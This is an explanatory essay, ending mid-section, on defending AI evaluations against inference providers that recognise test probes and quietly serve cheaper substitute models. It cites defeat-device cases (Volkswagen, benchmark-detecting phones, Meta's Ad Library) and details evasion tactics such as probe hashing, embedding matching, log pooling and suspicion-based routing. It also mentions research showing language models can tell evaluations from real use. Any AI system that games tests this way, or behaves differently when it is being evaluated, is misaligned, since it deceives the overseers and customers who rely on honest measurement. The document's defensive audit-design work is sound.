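# Hidden probes and short-lived assignments as defences against providers gaming evaluations

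## How providers can treat test traffic differently

Hidden probes and short-lived assignments are ways of testing an AI service so that its provider cannot give the tester better service than other customers. They matter most in paid inference, the business of running a trained model to answer other people's requests. Sellers of inference range from large companies with an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests over the internet) to open networks in which strangers rent out their own machines. In both cases the buyer sees only the text that comes back, so a seller that can tell when it is being tested has plenty of room to lower quality the rest of the time.

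Suppose a company advertises a large language model and charges for it, but sends 40 percent of its customers' requests to a smaller model that costs a fifth as much to run. Few customers notice, because the two models give similar answers to easy questions. The company also screens incoming requests and sends any it flags as tests to the large model.

The company in this example is the provider, meaning whoever is paid to run the model or do the task. In an open network, the provider's machine is called a worker. The evaluator is whoever tests the provider, such as a customer, a gateway that routes requests among several sellers, a benchmark operator, an auditor or a regulator. A probe is a request the evaluator sends to test the provider rather than to use the answer. Model substitution means answering with a cheaper or different model than the one advertised. A provider can keep substitution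 from being detected by special-casing, which means treating recognised probes differently from ordinary requests.

A provider that recognises most probes can hide most of its use of a smaller model. Suppose it correctly identifies a share *r* of probes (the recognition rate) and sends a share *s* of ordinary requests to the small model. The small model can only answer probes that the provider fails to recognise, so it answers a share *s*(1 − *r*) of all probes. With *s* at 40 percent and *r* at 90 percent, that is 4 percent. Sending ten times as many probes would catch more individual substitutions, but the estimate would only become more precise around 4 percent, while the small model would still answer 40 percent of customers' requests.

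### Three documented cases

The crudest way to recognise a test is by its name. *Huawei & Honor's Recent Benchmarking Behaviour* (Frumusanu and Cutress, 2018) described phones that raised their power limits whenever certain benchmark apps were running. These apps run a fixed graphics workload and report a score. Using custom editions from the benchmarks' developers, the two reviewers ran the same workload with the phone's detection on and off. The Honor Play managed about 127 frames per second when it recognised the benchmark and 67 when it did not, and it drew nearly twice the power at the higher frame rate.

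UL (2018), which publishes the 3DMark benchmark, then tested three phone models in its own laboratory with a private copy of the app that neither the public nor manufacturers could get. The two copies ran identical tests, yet scores from the public copy were up to 47 percent higher. UL concluded that the phones were recognising the app by name instead of adapting to the kind of work it did, and removed four models from its rankings.

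Huawei's software president told Frumusanu and Cutress that rivals published inflated scores too and that Huawei "cannot stay silent". In a joint statement with UL (2018) a day after the delisting, Huawei further explained that its phones used artificial intelligence to match resources to each situation. UL kept its rule that a device must run a benchmark like any other app. The rule has not ended the practice. According to UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026), phones made by Nubia scored up to 24 percent higher on the public app than on a renamed private copy. Nubia replied that it regards benchmarking as an indicator of potential performance under "controlled, high-load conditions", according to Android Authority's *These gaming phones got busted for cheating* (2026).

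Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised an emissions test from how it was run, so renaming would have done nothing to stop them. Regulators measure emissions on a chassis dynamometer, which holds a car in place while its wheels turn, and make the car follow a published speed profile. The standard American profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the profile lets any independent laboratory repeat the test, but it also lets carmakers know exactly what to look for.

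*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, analyses the engine software and describes two components: a monitor, which checks whether conditions rule out a test, and a modifier, which changes the car's behaviour if they do. In Volkswagen's version, the software assumed a test when the engine started if the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure were within set limits, as they easily were in everyday driving too. It then tracked distance against time and compared this with up to seven pairs of curves, several of which closely enclosed the path of a known test cycle. Once the car had strayed outside all of them, the software switched to its road settings. A notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, also lists the position of the steering wheel among the inputs. On the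 road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

The official test could not expose Volkswagen's software, because the cars performed perfectly whenever the test ran. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015) reports that a university study found high emissions on the road in 2014, and that Volkswagen eventually admitted to the software after regulators demanded an explanation. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted that nearly half a million vehicles had the software. Contag and colleagues later searched 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406 of them.

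Their analysis also applies to AI services in that the monitor can mistake ordinary use for a test, as long as it never makes the opposite mistake. Between 1991 and 1995 General Motors treated a running air conditioner as proof that a Cadillac was not under test, because laboratories tested with the air conditioning off. A driver who never switched it on got a cleaner car than General Motors intended, which did the company no harm with the regulator. The provider in the running example can be just as cautious and send doubtful requests to the large model. If it mistakes a customer for an evaluator, it loses the saving on one request, whereas the opposite mistake may expose it. This caution makes the provider harder to catch, but it also lets evaluators improve the service customers get. If probes look like 70 percent of ordinary traffic, a provider that wants to be safe has to use the large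 model for that 70 percent.

Meta's staff guessed what an evaluator would search for and removed scam advertisements in advance, so they did not need to detect the test. The company's Ad Library is a public, searchable database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta realised that Japanese regulators, angry about a wave of scam advertisements, were using it as a simple test of the company's efforts. Reuters (2025), working from internal documents, reported that in 2024 staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often searched to find fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted what looked fraudulent. The stated aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within months the searches turned up fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week and none in the last four days. Japan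 did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Staff went on to build keyword lists for other countries "to mimic what regulators may search for", according to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of the same investigation.

Meta denies that any of this was misleading. A spokesperson said that the deleted advertisements also left the platforms themselves, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams in front of users. Volkswagen's test behaviour, by contrast, benefited nobody outside the laboratory. Meta's special treatment lay in choosing where to remove scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as a reason to hide from a provider which of its answers an audit will count. The paper goes further than the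 evidence when it says that Meta monitored the regulators' own keywords, since Reuters describes popular searches by the library's Japanese users in general. The case is still the most worrying of the three for an evaluator, because it came to light through internal documents rather than outside measurement.

### Problems that look similar

UL's comparison of two identical apps under different names gives the clearest definition of special-casing, which is treating the same task differently because it shows signs of being a test. Several other practices also make a test score a poor guide to ordinary service, but this comparison would not detect them.

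Memorisation is the most familiar way for a test score to become inflated. If a model's training data included the questions and answers of a published test, the model will do well on those questions no matter who asks them. Disguising the evaluator as an ordinary customer therefore won't reveal memorisation, and the evaluator needs new questions instead.

A provider may also give the evaluator a different product from the one it offers the public. In 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* relays TechCrunch's report that this version differed from the one widely available to developers. The post also quotes a statement in which LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize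 for human preference", and announced changes to the leaderboard's policies. A Meta executive denied a related rumour that the company had trained its models to do well on particular benchmarks while concealing their weaknesses. Meta did not need to recognise test requests, because it had submitted the model for testing itself. An evaluator can avoid this problem by buying access as an ordinary customer, and a provider that wanted to cheat would then have to recognise which requests were tests.

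An honest provider's answers to the same question can also vary, because two deployments of the same model may run on different chips, round numbers differently or use different versions of the serving software. These differences don't depend on who is asking. UL makes a comparable allowance for phones by accepting a high-performance mode if it is off by default and the user switches it on. The allowance is harder to define for AI services, but any statistical test for model substitution has to allow for this variation, or the evaluator will accuse honest providers.

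### What the provider knows and wants

A defence is only as good as its assumptions about the adversary, the security term for an opponent. Godinot and colleagues assume a malicious provider that would rather falsify answers than pay to improve its system. The same assumption suits paid inference because an evaluator cannot tell in advance which providers are honest, even though most may be.

A provider trying to game an evaluation must read every request in full to answer it. It also sees the account, payment method, network address, and the time and order of requests. It can study the evaluator's published methods, keep its logs for years, and search them again once an old probe becomes public. It controls its own hardware and can claim anything about what runs there. However, it cannot read the evaluator's private files, break standard cryptography or predict a properly random number.

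Suppose the provider in the running example handles a million ordinary requests a day, at a cost of 1 cent each on the large model and 0.2 cents on the small one. Its financial motive for substitution is that sending 40 percent of them to the small model instead of the large one saves 3,200 dollars a day. If an evaluator adds a thousand probes, answering them all with the large model costs at most 8 dollars more than using the small one. Treating the evaluator well is therefore almost free, and the provider's only serious expense is telling probes from customers' requests. Meta had more money at stake. Reuters reports an internal estimate that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost roughly 2 billion dollars and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 percent.

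Providers can also pool what they see. If two competitors compare logs and find the same odd puzzle from two new accounts, they have probably found a probe, which will no longer work against either of them. In an open network, a single operator may run hundreds of workers and can make the comparison alone. The car industry offers a partial precedent. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine control units, had written test detection for both Volkswagen and Fiat, which each maker then enabled. Fiat's version was much simpler, a timer that cut back one emission control 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. Part of this evidence comes from Bosch documents found on car-tuning websites, whose authenticity the researchers could not fully guarantee, and Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device when they wrote. The case also shows a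 shared supplier rather than rivals exchanging observations, so it is a weaker precedent for pooling. The risk to an evaluator is much the same, though, because once one party works out how to recognise a test, others can use the same method.

Godinot and colleagues reduce all these powers to one number, *q*, the chance that a provider fails to recognise a known-answer probe. Such a probe, which they call a canary, is one whose correct answer the evaluator already holds. In the running example, *q* is 1 − *r*. An evaluator cannot simply look up *q*, and pooling can lower it from one week to the next.

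### Nonces, commitments and beacons

Three devices from cryptography help an evaluator against such a provider.

A nonce is a value used only once, which ties a response to a single request. For example, the evaluator sends a document to summarise with the value 7F3A, and the provider must digitally sign the summary and the value together. The provider cannot pass off yesterday's signed summary as today's, because it contains yesterday's value. It could still attach an old summary to the new value and sign again, so a nonce gives more protection when the work itself depends on the value.

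A commitment is a short cryptographic digest that fixes some data without revealing it. Suppose an evaluator plans to check jobs 3 and 8 out of ten. It combines the plan with a long random string, computes the digest and publishes only the digest. Later it reveals the plan and the string, and anyone can recompute the digest to confirm that the plan never changed. Ten jobs make only 45 possible pairs, so without the random string a provider could compute all 45 digests and see which one matched. Providers can make commitments too. In the audit that Godinot and colleagues propose, a digest stops the provider from changing its answers once the auditor starts reading them.

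A randomness beacon is a public source that publishes, at set times, random values that nobody can predict or bias. Suppose a provider delivers ten jobs by noon, under a rule that the last digit of the beacon's 12:05 value determines which job the evaluator checks, with 0 meaning job 10. If the value is 4827, the evaluator checks job 7. Because nobody could predict or influence that value, the provider could not save its best work for the checked job, and the evaluator could not choose a job out of spite.

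### The evaluator's four choices

An evaluator can defend against this adversary in four ways. It can disguise its probes, matching their content, timing and origin to those of ordinary requests so that *r* stays low. It can keep assignments fresh by giving each one (one job for one provider) its own nonce and deadline, so that stored answers are useless and providers have little time to confer. It can use late selection, choosing which jobs to check only after the provider has delivered them, so that there is no probe to recognise while the provider is working. Where the provider has to know that an audit is under way, as in many regulatory inspections, the evaluator can still hide the scoring by asking for many answers and concealing which of them will count.

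## Making live probes hard to recognise

A probe has to resemble ordinary requests in every way the provider can see. A probe worded exactly like a customer's request is useless if the provider knows the account belongs to a tester, and a new account helps little if it only sends a published benchmark. The evaluator therefore has to identify each difference between its probes and ordinary requests, and decide whether removing it is worth the money and the loss of precision.

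Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a dishonest provider would use such differences, a tactic they call benchmark evasion. The provider stores known test prompts and compares every incoming prompt with them. When it finds a match, it lets the advertised model answer, or returns an answer saved from that model, along with any technical data the evaluator asked for. All other prompts go to the cheaper model. A careful provider would also substitute less often whenever traffic resembled an audit, for instance when the same prompt kept coming back. Cai and colleagues did not measure how well this works, but it needs only standard software.

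### Account, payment and network origin

The account is the easiest cue to use, because the provider doesn't have to read the request. Benchmark operators often test with access keys that the provider issued for benchmarking. Artificial Analysis, a widely used comparison site, tests with a mixture of anonymous accounts, accounts holding credits and keys provided for benchmarking, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. Where its main measurements don't come from an anonymous account, it registers a separate anonymous account to check that the provider is not manipulating performance.

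The check works like UL's private copy of 3DMark. If the known account gets faster or better answers than the anonymous one, the provider is treating that account specially. Equal results could mean that the provider is honest, or that it recognises the tests by their wording and gives both accounts the good service, since mystery shopping removes only the account cue.

Network origin is a weaker cue. Artificial Analysis publishes that it runs its benchmark from a single Google data-centre region, but many real customers use the same region, so location alone would not identify the benchmark's requests. A provider could narrow the search considerably by also looking for a new account and a repetitive workload. Spreading requests over several regions would make the probes harder to recognise, but it would undermine a speed test, because a fixed location makes two providers' figures comparable.

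Buying access without being recognised takes more than paying for tokens. Accounts opened by one organisation tend to share a payment card, billing address or telephone number, so a provider that finds one can find the rest. A private evaluator that invents customers to avoid this may break the provider's terms, so it is usually better to ask real customers to send some probes from their own accounts. A gateway can already hide its probes by sending them under the same key as its customers' traffic, as long as it doesn't label each request with the customer it came from.

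### Settings and labels

Besides its text, an API request includes settings such as the temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words), the maximum length of the answer and whether the model may reason before replying. Testing software tends to set these in ways that customers rarely do.

The probes in *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) show how recognisable a probe can be. Bruckner identifies models from their one-word answers to trivial prompts, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100, because each model favours certain answers. Every request switched reasoning off, asked for a one-word answer and capped the answer at 16 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Bruckner had planned a cap of 12, but several vendors' systems rejected anything below 16. His probes therefore use the lowest cap those vendors allow, which few paying customers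 have any reason to choose.

Evaluators can make probes harder to recognise by copying the settings that ordinary customers use and extracting the needed word from a longer answer. This uses more tokens and produces more unusable replies. It can also spoil the measurement, because a model that reasons before picking a number may pick differently from one that answers at once. For this reason, Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning he could not switch off.

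Labels are easier to fix. Session names, customer identifiers and the name of the software library should look like those of other customers, and an evaluator can check this by reading its own outgoing requests. The evaluator may have good reasons to tag some test sessions, but it can't use those sessions to learn how the provider treats customers who don't tag theirs.

### Timing and volume

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) describes a benchmark that continuously measures 78 endpoints, each being one model as sold by one provider in one configuration. Its speed probes run every five minutes, a regularity that no group of customers shows. An evaluator can instead draw its sending times at random from the daily pattern of real traffic, which has almost no drawback when the aim is to measure average speed. When the aim is to identify the model, however, the provider may install a legitimate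 software update during a week of spread-out requests, and the evaluator will then be comparing a mixture of two systems with its reference.

Disguising the volume of probes costs more. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose an audit for resellers of model access that needs only 250 short requests. They estimate that it costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. However, if a new account sends only those 250 requests, all of its traffic is probes. If the evaluator hides each probe among 19 ordinary requests at a cent apiece, the cover traffic costs 47.50 dollars, about a thousand times as much as the most expensive of the four audits. A business that audits its own supplier pays nothing extra because it would send the ordinary requests anyway, which gives customers and gateways a large advantage over outside benchmark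 operators.

### Hiding how many answers are known

Mixing probes with real work also hides how many probes there are. The idea predates commercial AI. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) considered projects that split a huge search among many strangers' computers. Each participant must apply a function to every input in a range and report any input whose output is on a given list. A lazy participant could search a tenth of the range and report that it found nothing.

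They proposed planting known answers, which they called ringers. Before handing out a range, the supervisor picks a few inputs from it at random, computes their outputs and adds these to the list. A participant that searches the whole range will find every planted input, while one that skips most of it will probably miss some. The function must be easy to compute but hard to reverse, so that the participant cannot work backwards from the list.

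A participant that knows the number of ringers can stop as soon as it has found the last one. With one ringer hidden at random among 100 inputs, it can stop after about 50 on average, and with five it can stop after about 84, which still lets it skip a sixth of the work. Golle and Mironov therefore added decoys, outputs that no input in the range produces, so that a participant never knows whether it has found every ringer.

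*AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to checking software. It pays strangers to look for flaws in a program by solving logical problems derived from it. An ordinary bug bounty rewards only people who find something, so a lack of reports may mean that the program is sound or that nobody looked. *AGORA* also accepts reports that a program passed, so it needs a way to gauge whether the person reporting did the work. To do this, it hides problems with known answers in the bundles it hands out.

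Fixing the number of probes also helps a provider cheat on live inference. Suppose a contract says that ten of every thousand requests will be known-answer probes. A provider can rank the thousand by how suspicious they look, and once it is confident that it has found the ten, it can serve the other 990 as cheaply as it likes. The evaluator should therefore draw the number of probes in each batch at random and sometimes include none. Its estimates for individual batches will then vary in precision, but little precision is lost over many batches.

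### Wording and subject

How much rewording a probe needs depends on how the provider searches for it. Cai and colleagues mention three methods. A provider can reduce each prompt to a hash, a short digest of its exact characters, and look that up in a table. It can search for known strings inside a longer prompt. Or it can convert prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Changing one word defeats the hash lookup, and rearranging the sentence usually defeats the string search, but neither does much against embeddings. If a question is already public and the provider is determined, the evaluator therefore needs a new question rather than a reworded one.

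Even a new question can look like a test. Benchmark questions tend to be self-contained and correctly spelled, with one short answer that a program can mark. Real requests refer to attached documents and earlier messages, leave things out and often have no correct answer. Bruckner criticises identification methods that depend on specially engineered prompts, arguing that a provider could easily recognise the prompts.

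The evaluator can model probes on customers' requests, for instance by filling realistic templates with details generated from a nonce. But many of the answers would be hard to mark, since a request such as "make this email friendlier" has thousands of good ones. If the evaluator uses only requests with checkable answers, it will test arithmetic, data extraction and code far more often than customers ask for them, and a provider could reserve the large model for those subjects.

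An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model, without deciding which answer is right. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with software tools. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one the model calls. Models have stable preferences among such tools, so a substitute tends to choose differently. In a test of 12 models, Wang and colleagues replaced the tools' names with random neutral strings and, separately, paraphrased all the descriptions. With either change, the method still distinguished all 66 pairs of different models and never rejected a model compared with itself. An evaluator can therefore vary the probes' wording considerably without weakening the test, although a tool with a meaningless name would itself look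 odd.

### Repetition across time and providers

The clearest evidence that reused probes can be recognised comes from research on crowdsourcing. Companies that pay people for small online tasks, such as labelling pictures, often mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, showed how a group of workers could find them. Each worker installs a browser plug-in that reports the questions they see to a shared server. A company shows its few gold questions to many workers, so these questions appear far more often than ordinary tasks. The server estimates which questions are likely to be gold, and the plug-in marks them on the screen.

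The attack is hard to stop because gold questions are repeated far more often than ordinary tasks. Suppose 1,000 workers each answer 10 gold questions from a set of 50, while each ordinary task goes to three workers. If 50 of the workers collude, they will see each gold question ten times on average, and each ordinary task only 0.15 times. To make each gold question as rare as an ordinary task, the company could use it only three times, so it would need more than 3,300 gold questions instead of 50. According to Checco and colleagues, generating gold questions by program or randomising them in various ways did not defeat the attack.

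They built the system and tested it with data from a real crowdsourcing platform, work they extended in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020). Workers who used it spent more time on the questions it marked, but they did not completely neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. That result is reassuring about those workers but less so about AI providers, because nobody has to make an effort or wrestle with their conscience each time a request is routed to a cheaper model.

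Gao and colleagues' Token Arena changes its sets of speed prompts daily and varies their length and random seed, so that a provider can't look fast by caching recent prompts or answers. Its identity test has much less protection, because it compares an endpoint's output with the original developer's on a fixed set of 1,024 prompts. A provider could recognise these prompts by storing their hashes, which would take up only a few dozen kilobytes. Token Arena's quality tests also send the same prompts to every endpoint that sells a given model. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* similarly describes running a fixed set of evaluations on every provider's endpoint and expressing the score as a percentage of what the company's own copy of the model achieves.

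Giving every provider the same fixed set of probes keeps the comparison fair, because if two providers answer different questions, one may get easier ones. An evaluator can keep most of that fairness by writing a large pool of probes and giving each provider its own random selection, so that the average difficulty is about the same for everyone. Two providers that compare logs will then find few matches. However, individual comparisons become noisier, so the evaluator has to send more probes, and it also has to pay for writing the pool.

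Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a provider learns an old set of probes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to imitate the tool choices of the larger Qwen2.5-7B in 48 situations, then tested whether the substitution could be detected, counting a *p*-value below 0.05 as detection. On the 48 training situations the *p*-value was 1.00, so the substitute went undetected. On 12 situations left out of the training it was 0.013, which counted as detection but would have missed a stricter threshold of 0.01. The result supports the general point that imitation doesn't transfer well to new probes, but it comes from one pair of small models and one set of unseen probes, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap would be elsewhere.

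A provider that recognises individual probes could replay the advertised model's answers in the same proportions as that model. Wang and colleagues argue that their test could never detect this on probes the provider already knew, but that the provider would have to use its substitute for any others. They did not test this experimentally. They did test a simpler approach, instructing a substitute to behave like the advertised model. Telling it which model to imitate, describing that model's general preferences and showing it examples from other probes all failed to get it past the test.

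They recommend keeping some probes private and scoring them separately. This preserves a clean measurement and helps the evaluator decide when to retire old probes. A provider that does much better on old probes than on new ones of equal difficulty has probably learned the old ones. The comparison requires the evaluator to assign probes to the old and new groups at random when it writes them, because otherwise the new ones might just be harder.

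### Cheap tests that stand out

Some of the most economical ways to identify a model are also the easiest to spot, because they rely on asking the same question many times. For example, one random number reveals very little about a model, so a probe might request one fifty times and use the distribution of the answers to identify the model.

Bruckner used ten tasks in four languages to fingerprint 165 models for less than 35 dollars. An audit that uses 16 of the 40 task-language combinations, each repeated 15 times, takes 240 requests. Its equal error rate is 9.5 percent, meaning that at the balanced setting it wrongly rejects 9.5 percent of honest endpoints and wrongly accepts the same share of impostors. Bruckner claims that his probes are indistinguishable from ordinary traffic and that evaluators could reword them endlessly. The first claim may hold for a single request, but it is hard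 to believe of an account that asks for a random colour 15 times in Arabic. The providers' software had already detected some of the repetition, since 13.4 percent of the requests reported a cache hit, which occurs when the opening of a prompt matches one the server has recently processed. He left the experiment on rewording to future work.

Miao and colleagues propose a test that asks a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, and repeats each of five prompts 50 times. For the four models they examined most closely, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5 percent of the time. They acknowledge that a reseller might recognise the probes and send them to the advertised model, and their way of combining the evidence offers some protection. If a reseller recognised four of the prompts and the fifth still gave the strongest result the method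 allows, a *p*-value of 0.0001, the combined value would be about 0.0005, which is easily low enough to detect the substitution. But the five prompts are published together, so a reseller that knows four will surely know the fifth. When they estimate what share of requests a substitute answers, they also assume that routing does not depend on the request, which would be false for a provider that recognises probes and routes them differently.

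Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random digits or strings and calculate in advance how many repetitions they need. In one experiment, they sent a single prompt 80 times to simulated resellers that used a substitute model for 30 percent of requests. They detected the substitution 85 percent of the time on average, excluding 54 of 272 model pairs that were too similar to separate well. The resellers picked requests for the substitute at random, so this experiment did not test resellers that know the probes, which they list among their further stress tests.

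*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a test that avoids repeating prompts, so that a provider would find no telltale pattern in the queries. For each prompt, the evaluator buys one answer from the provider and generates many more with its own copy of the advertised model. It scores all the answers by how predictable their words are to that copy, then notes where the provider's answer ranks. If the provider is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. If they bunch together, the provider is probably running something else. Because the test needs only one answer per prompt, the prompts can be as varied as real traffic.

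To use this disguise, the evaluator needs a copy of the model that reveals the probabilities of its words, which an outsider can get for an openly released model but often not for a closed one. The test also reacts to small differences unrelated to substitution, such as the hidden instructions that many providers add to each request. Wang and colleagues simulated this by running five unchanged models with three different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's text), the shortest of which was a single space. The rank-based test wrongly rejected 8 of the 15 combinations, while their own tool-choice test wrongly rejected one. Fifteen trials with small models, run by the developers of a competing test, are not conclusive, but the difference is large enough to worry anyone who plans to accuse a provider based on one method.

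| Test | What one audit sends | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word answers (Bruckner) | 16 prompts, 15 times each | Repetition, very low length limit, reasoning switched off |
| Choice from a short list (Miao and colleagues) | 5 prompts, 50 times each | Five published prompts |
| Random digits or strings (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 prompt, 80 times in the experiment above | Repetition, no evident purpose |
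| Choice of tool (Wang and colleagues) | 20 situations, 50 times each | Repetition, several tools for one job |
| Rank-based uniformity (Zhu and colleagues) | Many prompts, once each | Only the choice of prompts |

An evaluator can combine rows of the table by running a cheap, conspicuous test often, to catch providers that don't look for probes, and a well-disguised one occasionally. If the conspicuous test finds the right model and the disguised one finds another, that is evidence of special-casing, provided the evaluator has ruled out innocent causes such as hidden system prompts.

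A provider can also pass these tests by using the genuine model for only some requests. When Wang and colleagues let the genuine model answer a random half of the requests, their test accepted both of the substitutes they tried. The provider in the running example uses the large model for 60 percent of requests, so it might pass at that sample size even if it recognised none of the probes. Sending more requests would help in that case, but disguising the probes better would not.

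### Measuring the recognition rate

An evaluator can estimate how well its probes are disguised by trying to detect them as a provider would. It collects real requests, with permission, and mixes them with its own probes. A classifier that has not seen the labels then ranks every request by how much it looks like a test. The classifier might be a language model with suitable instructions, a program trained on retired probes, or both. The evaluator should give it everything the provider would see, including settings, timing and the account's earlier requests.

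Language models are already reasonably good at telling evaluations from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an AUC of 0.83. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real interaction, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A simple human baseline reached 0.92. Many of the tests were well-known public benchmarks that nobody had tried to disguise, which made the task easier than an evaluator would want. But the models saw no account details or timing, and much stronger models have come out since.

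The provider chooses a threshold for how suspicious a request must look before it gets the large model, so an AUC alone does not determine the recognition rate. A lower threshold catches more probes but flags more customers. The share of probes above the threshold is the hit rate, *h*, and the share of customers' requests above it is the false-alarm rate. Reading off the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 or 5 percent, as one would for a spam filter, badly underestimates the danger when a provider substitutes only part of the time.

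The provider in the running example will send 60 percent of customers' requests to the large model anyway, so it can flag the most suspicious 60 percent without sending the large model any more requests. The evaluator should therefore read off the hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of customers' requests that the small model answers.

Suppose the suspicion scores of probes and real requests follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the AUC of 0.83. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the provider catches only 38 percent of probes. If it then picks at random which of the remaining requests go to the small model, that model answers about 26 percent of probes, which an evaluator has a fair chance of noticing. If the provider instead sends the least suspicious 40 percent of requests to the small model, that model answers only about 5 percent of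 probes.

A hit rate of 95 percent sounds like near-total recognition, but some of it is luck. If the probes were perfectly disguised, the provider would still flag 60 percent of them, simply because it flags 60 percent of everything. To get the recognition rate *r* that belongs in the earlier formula *s*(1 − *r*), the evaluator has to remove this part:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *h*)/*s*

With perfect disguise, *h* is 0.6 and *r* is 0. With the unrounded hit rate of 94.5 percent, *r* is about 0.86. If the evaluator measured that hit rate with 500 probes, sampling error alone would put *r* between 0.81 and 0.91.

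By the same calculation, cheating is hardest to expose when a provider substitutes the small model for only a small share of requests. A provider that wants to send 95 percent of customers' requests to the small model can flag only 5 percent as possible probes, and with the same classifier the small model ends up answering 62 percent of probes. A provider that substitutes only 10 percent can flag the other 90 percent, and the small model then answers less than half a percent of probes. Bruckner's argument that mixing probes with ordinary traffic makes filtering expensive is therefore true for a provider that substitutes most requests but mostly false for one that substitutes few.

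Any figure obtained this way is a lower limit on what a provider could achieve, because the provider has more data and perhaps some leaked probes. The evaluator should use the most successful of several classifiers and keep closely related probes together when dividing them between training and testing. Otherwise, the classifier will appear to recognise new probes when it has only seen similar ones in training. The evaluator should also score whole accounts as well as single requests, since fifteen requests for a random colour look suspicious even though one may look innocent. It should repeat the exercise whenever it changes its probes or a much stronger model appears.

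### Replaying customers' requests

Real customer requests make the most convincing probes. A gateway has millions of them in its logs, with spelling mistakes, half-finished thoughts and odd formatting that are hard to invent. It could send a selection to a provider as probes and compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The provider would then be able to learn almost nothing from a request's wording or subject about whether it was a probe.

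Customers' requests may contain medical questions, trade secrets or a stranger's address. A customer's agreement to let one provider process a request does not by itself allow the gateway to send it to a second provider or store it for testing. In the European Union, data-protection law restricts how companies can use personal data for purposes other than the one they collected it for, and business contracts are often stricter.

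Sending the request back to the provider that first answered it discloses nothing new to that provider, but it creates an exact duplicate in the provider's logs, which is one of the simplest cues to look for. Users also repeat requests, for instance by pressing a retry button, but usually within seconds and from the same account. A probe that repeats a request a week later from a different account is therefore easier to recognise. Sending the request to another provider avoids the duplicate but discloses the request to that provider.

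Editing the requests helps only partly. Replacing names with placeholders such as "[NAME]" protects people but shows that the text has been processed. Inserting invented names is better, though the rest of the text may still identify someone, as in a question about a rare illness in a small town. The gateway could also have a language model write new requests in the style of the old ones. These are safer to use, but they tend to lack the untidiness that made the originals worth copying, and the gateway would have to run them through its blind classifier like any other probe.

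Explicit consent is the soundest basis for reusing customer requests as probes. A gateway can invite customers to donate requests, perhaps in exchange for a discount, then exclude sensitive categories and delete the material after a set time. Volunteers will differ from other customers. A law firm, for example, is unlikely to join, so a provider that recognised legal work could degrade it without much risk of being caught. The gateway can look for such gaps by comparing the subjects of donated requests with coarse totals for all its traffic, and write artificial probes for the missing subjects.

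Once a customer has consented, the gateway may not need to replay the request to the provider. The rank-based test needs only one answer from the provider per prompt, and the customer has already received one. If the gateway holds its own copy of the advertised model, it can run the donated request there and see where the provider's answer ranks. The provider has no probe to recognise, because it was answering a real customer.

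## Binding each assignment to a nonce and a deadline

An evaluator learns little from even a well-disguised probe if the provider has already stored the right answer to it. The evaluator can prevent this by making every probe new and accepting each answer only once, from one provider and within a short time.

### One assignment from start to finish

Suppose a gateway is checking whether a provider is running the large model it advertises. The gateway draws a random nonce, typically 128 bits, which is long enough that the same nonce will practically never come up twice. It combines the nonce with a secret key to produce a seed, and a program uses the seed to fill in a template. Here the template is a chain of emails about late deliveries, and the seed determines the names, dates, weights and order of events. The probe ends with a question about the weight of the heaviest delayed shipment.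 Because the program chose the weights, the gateway can compute the answer without using a model.

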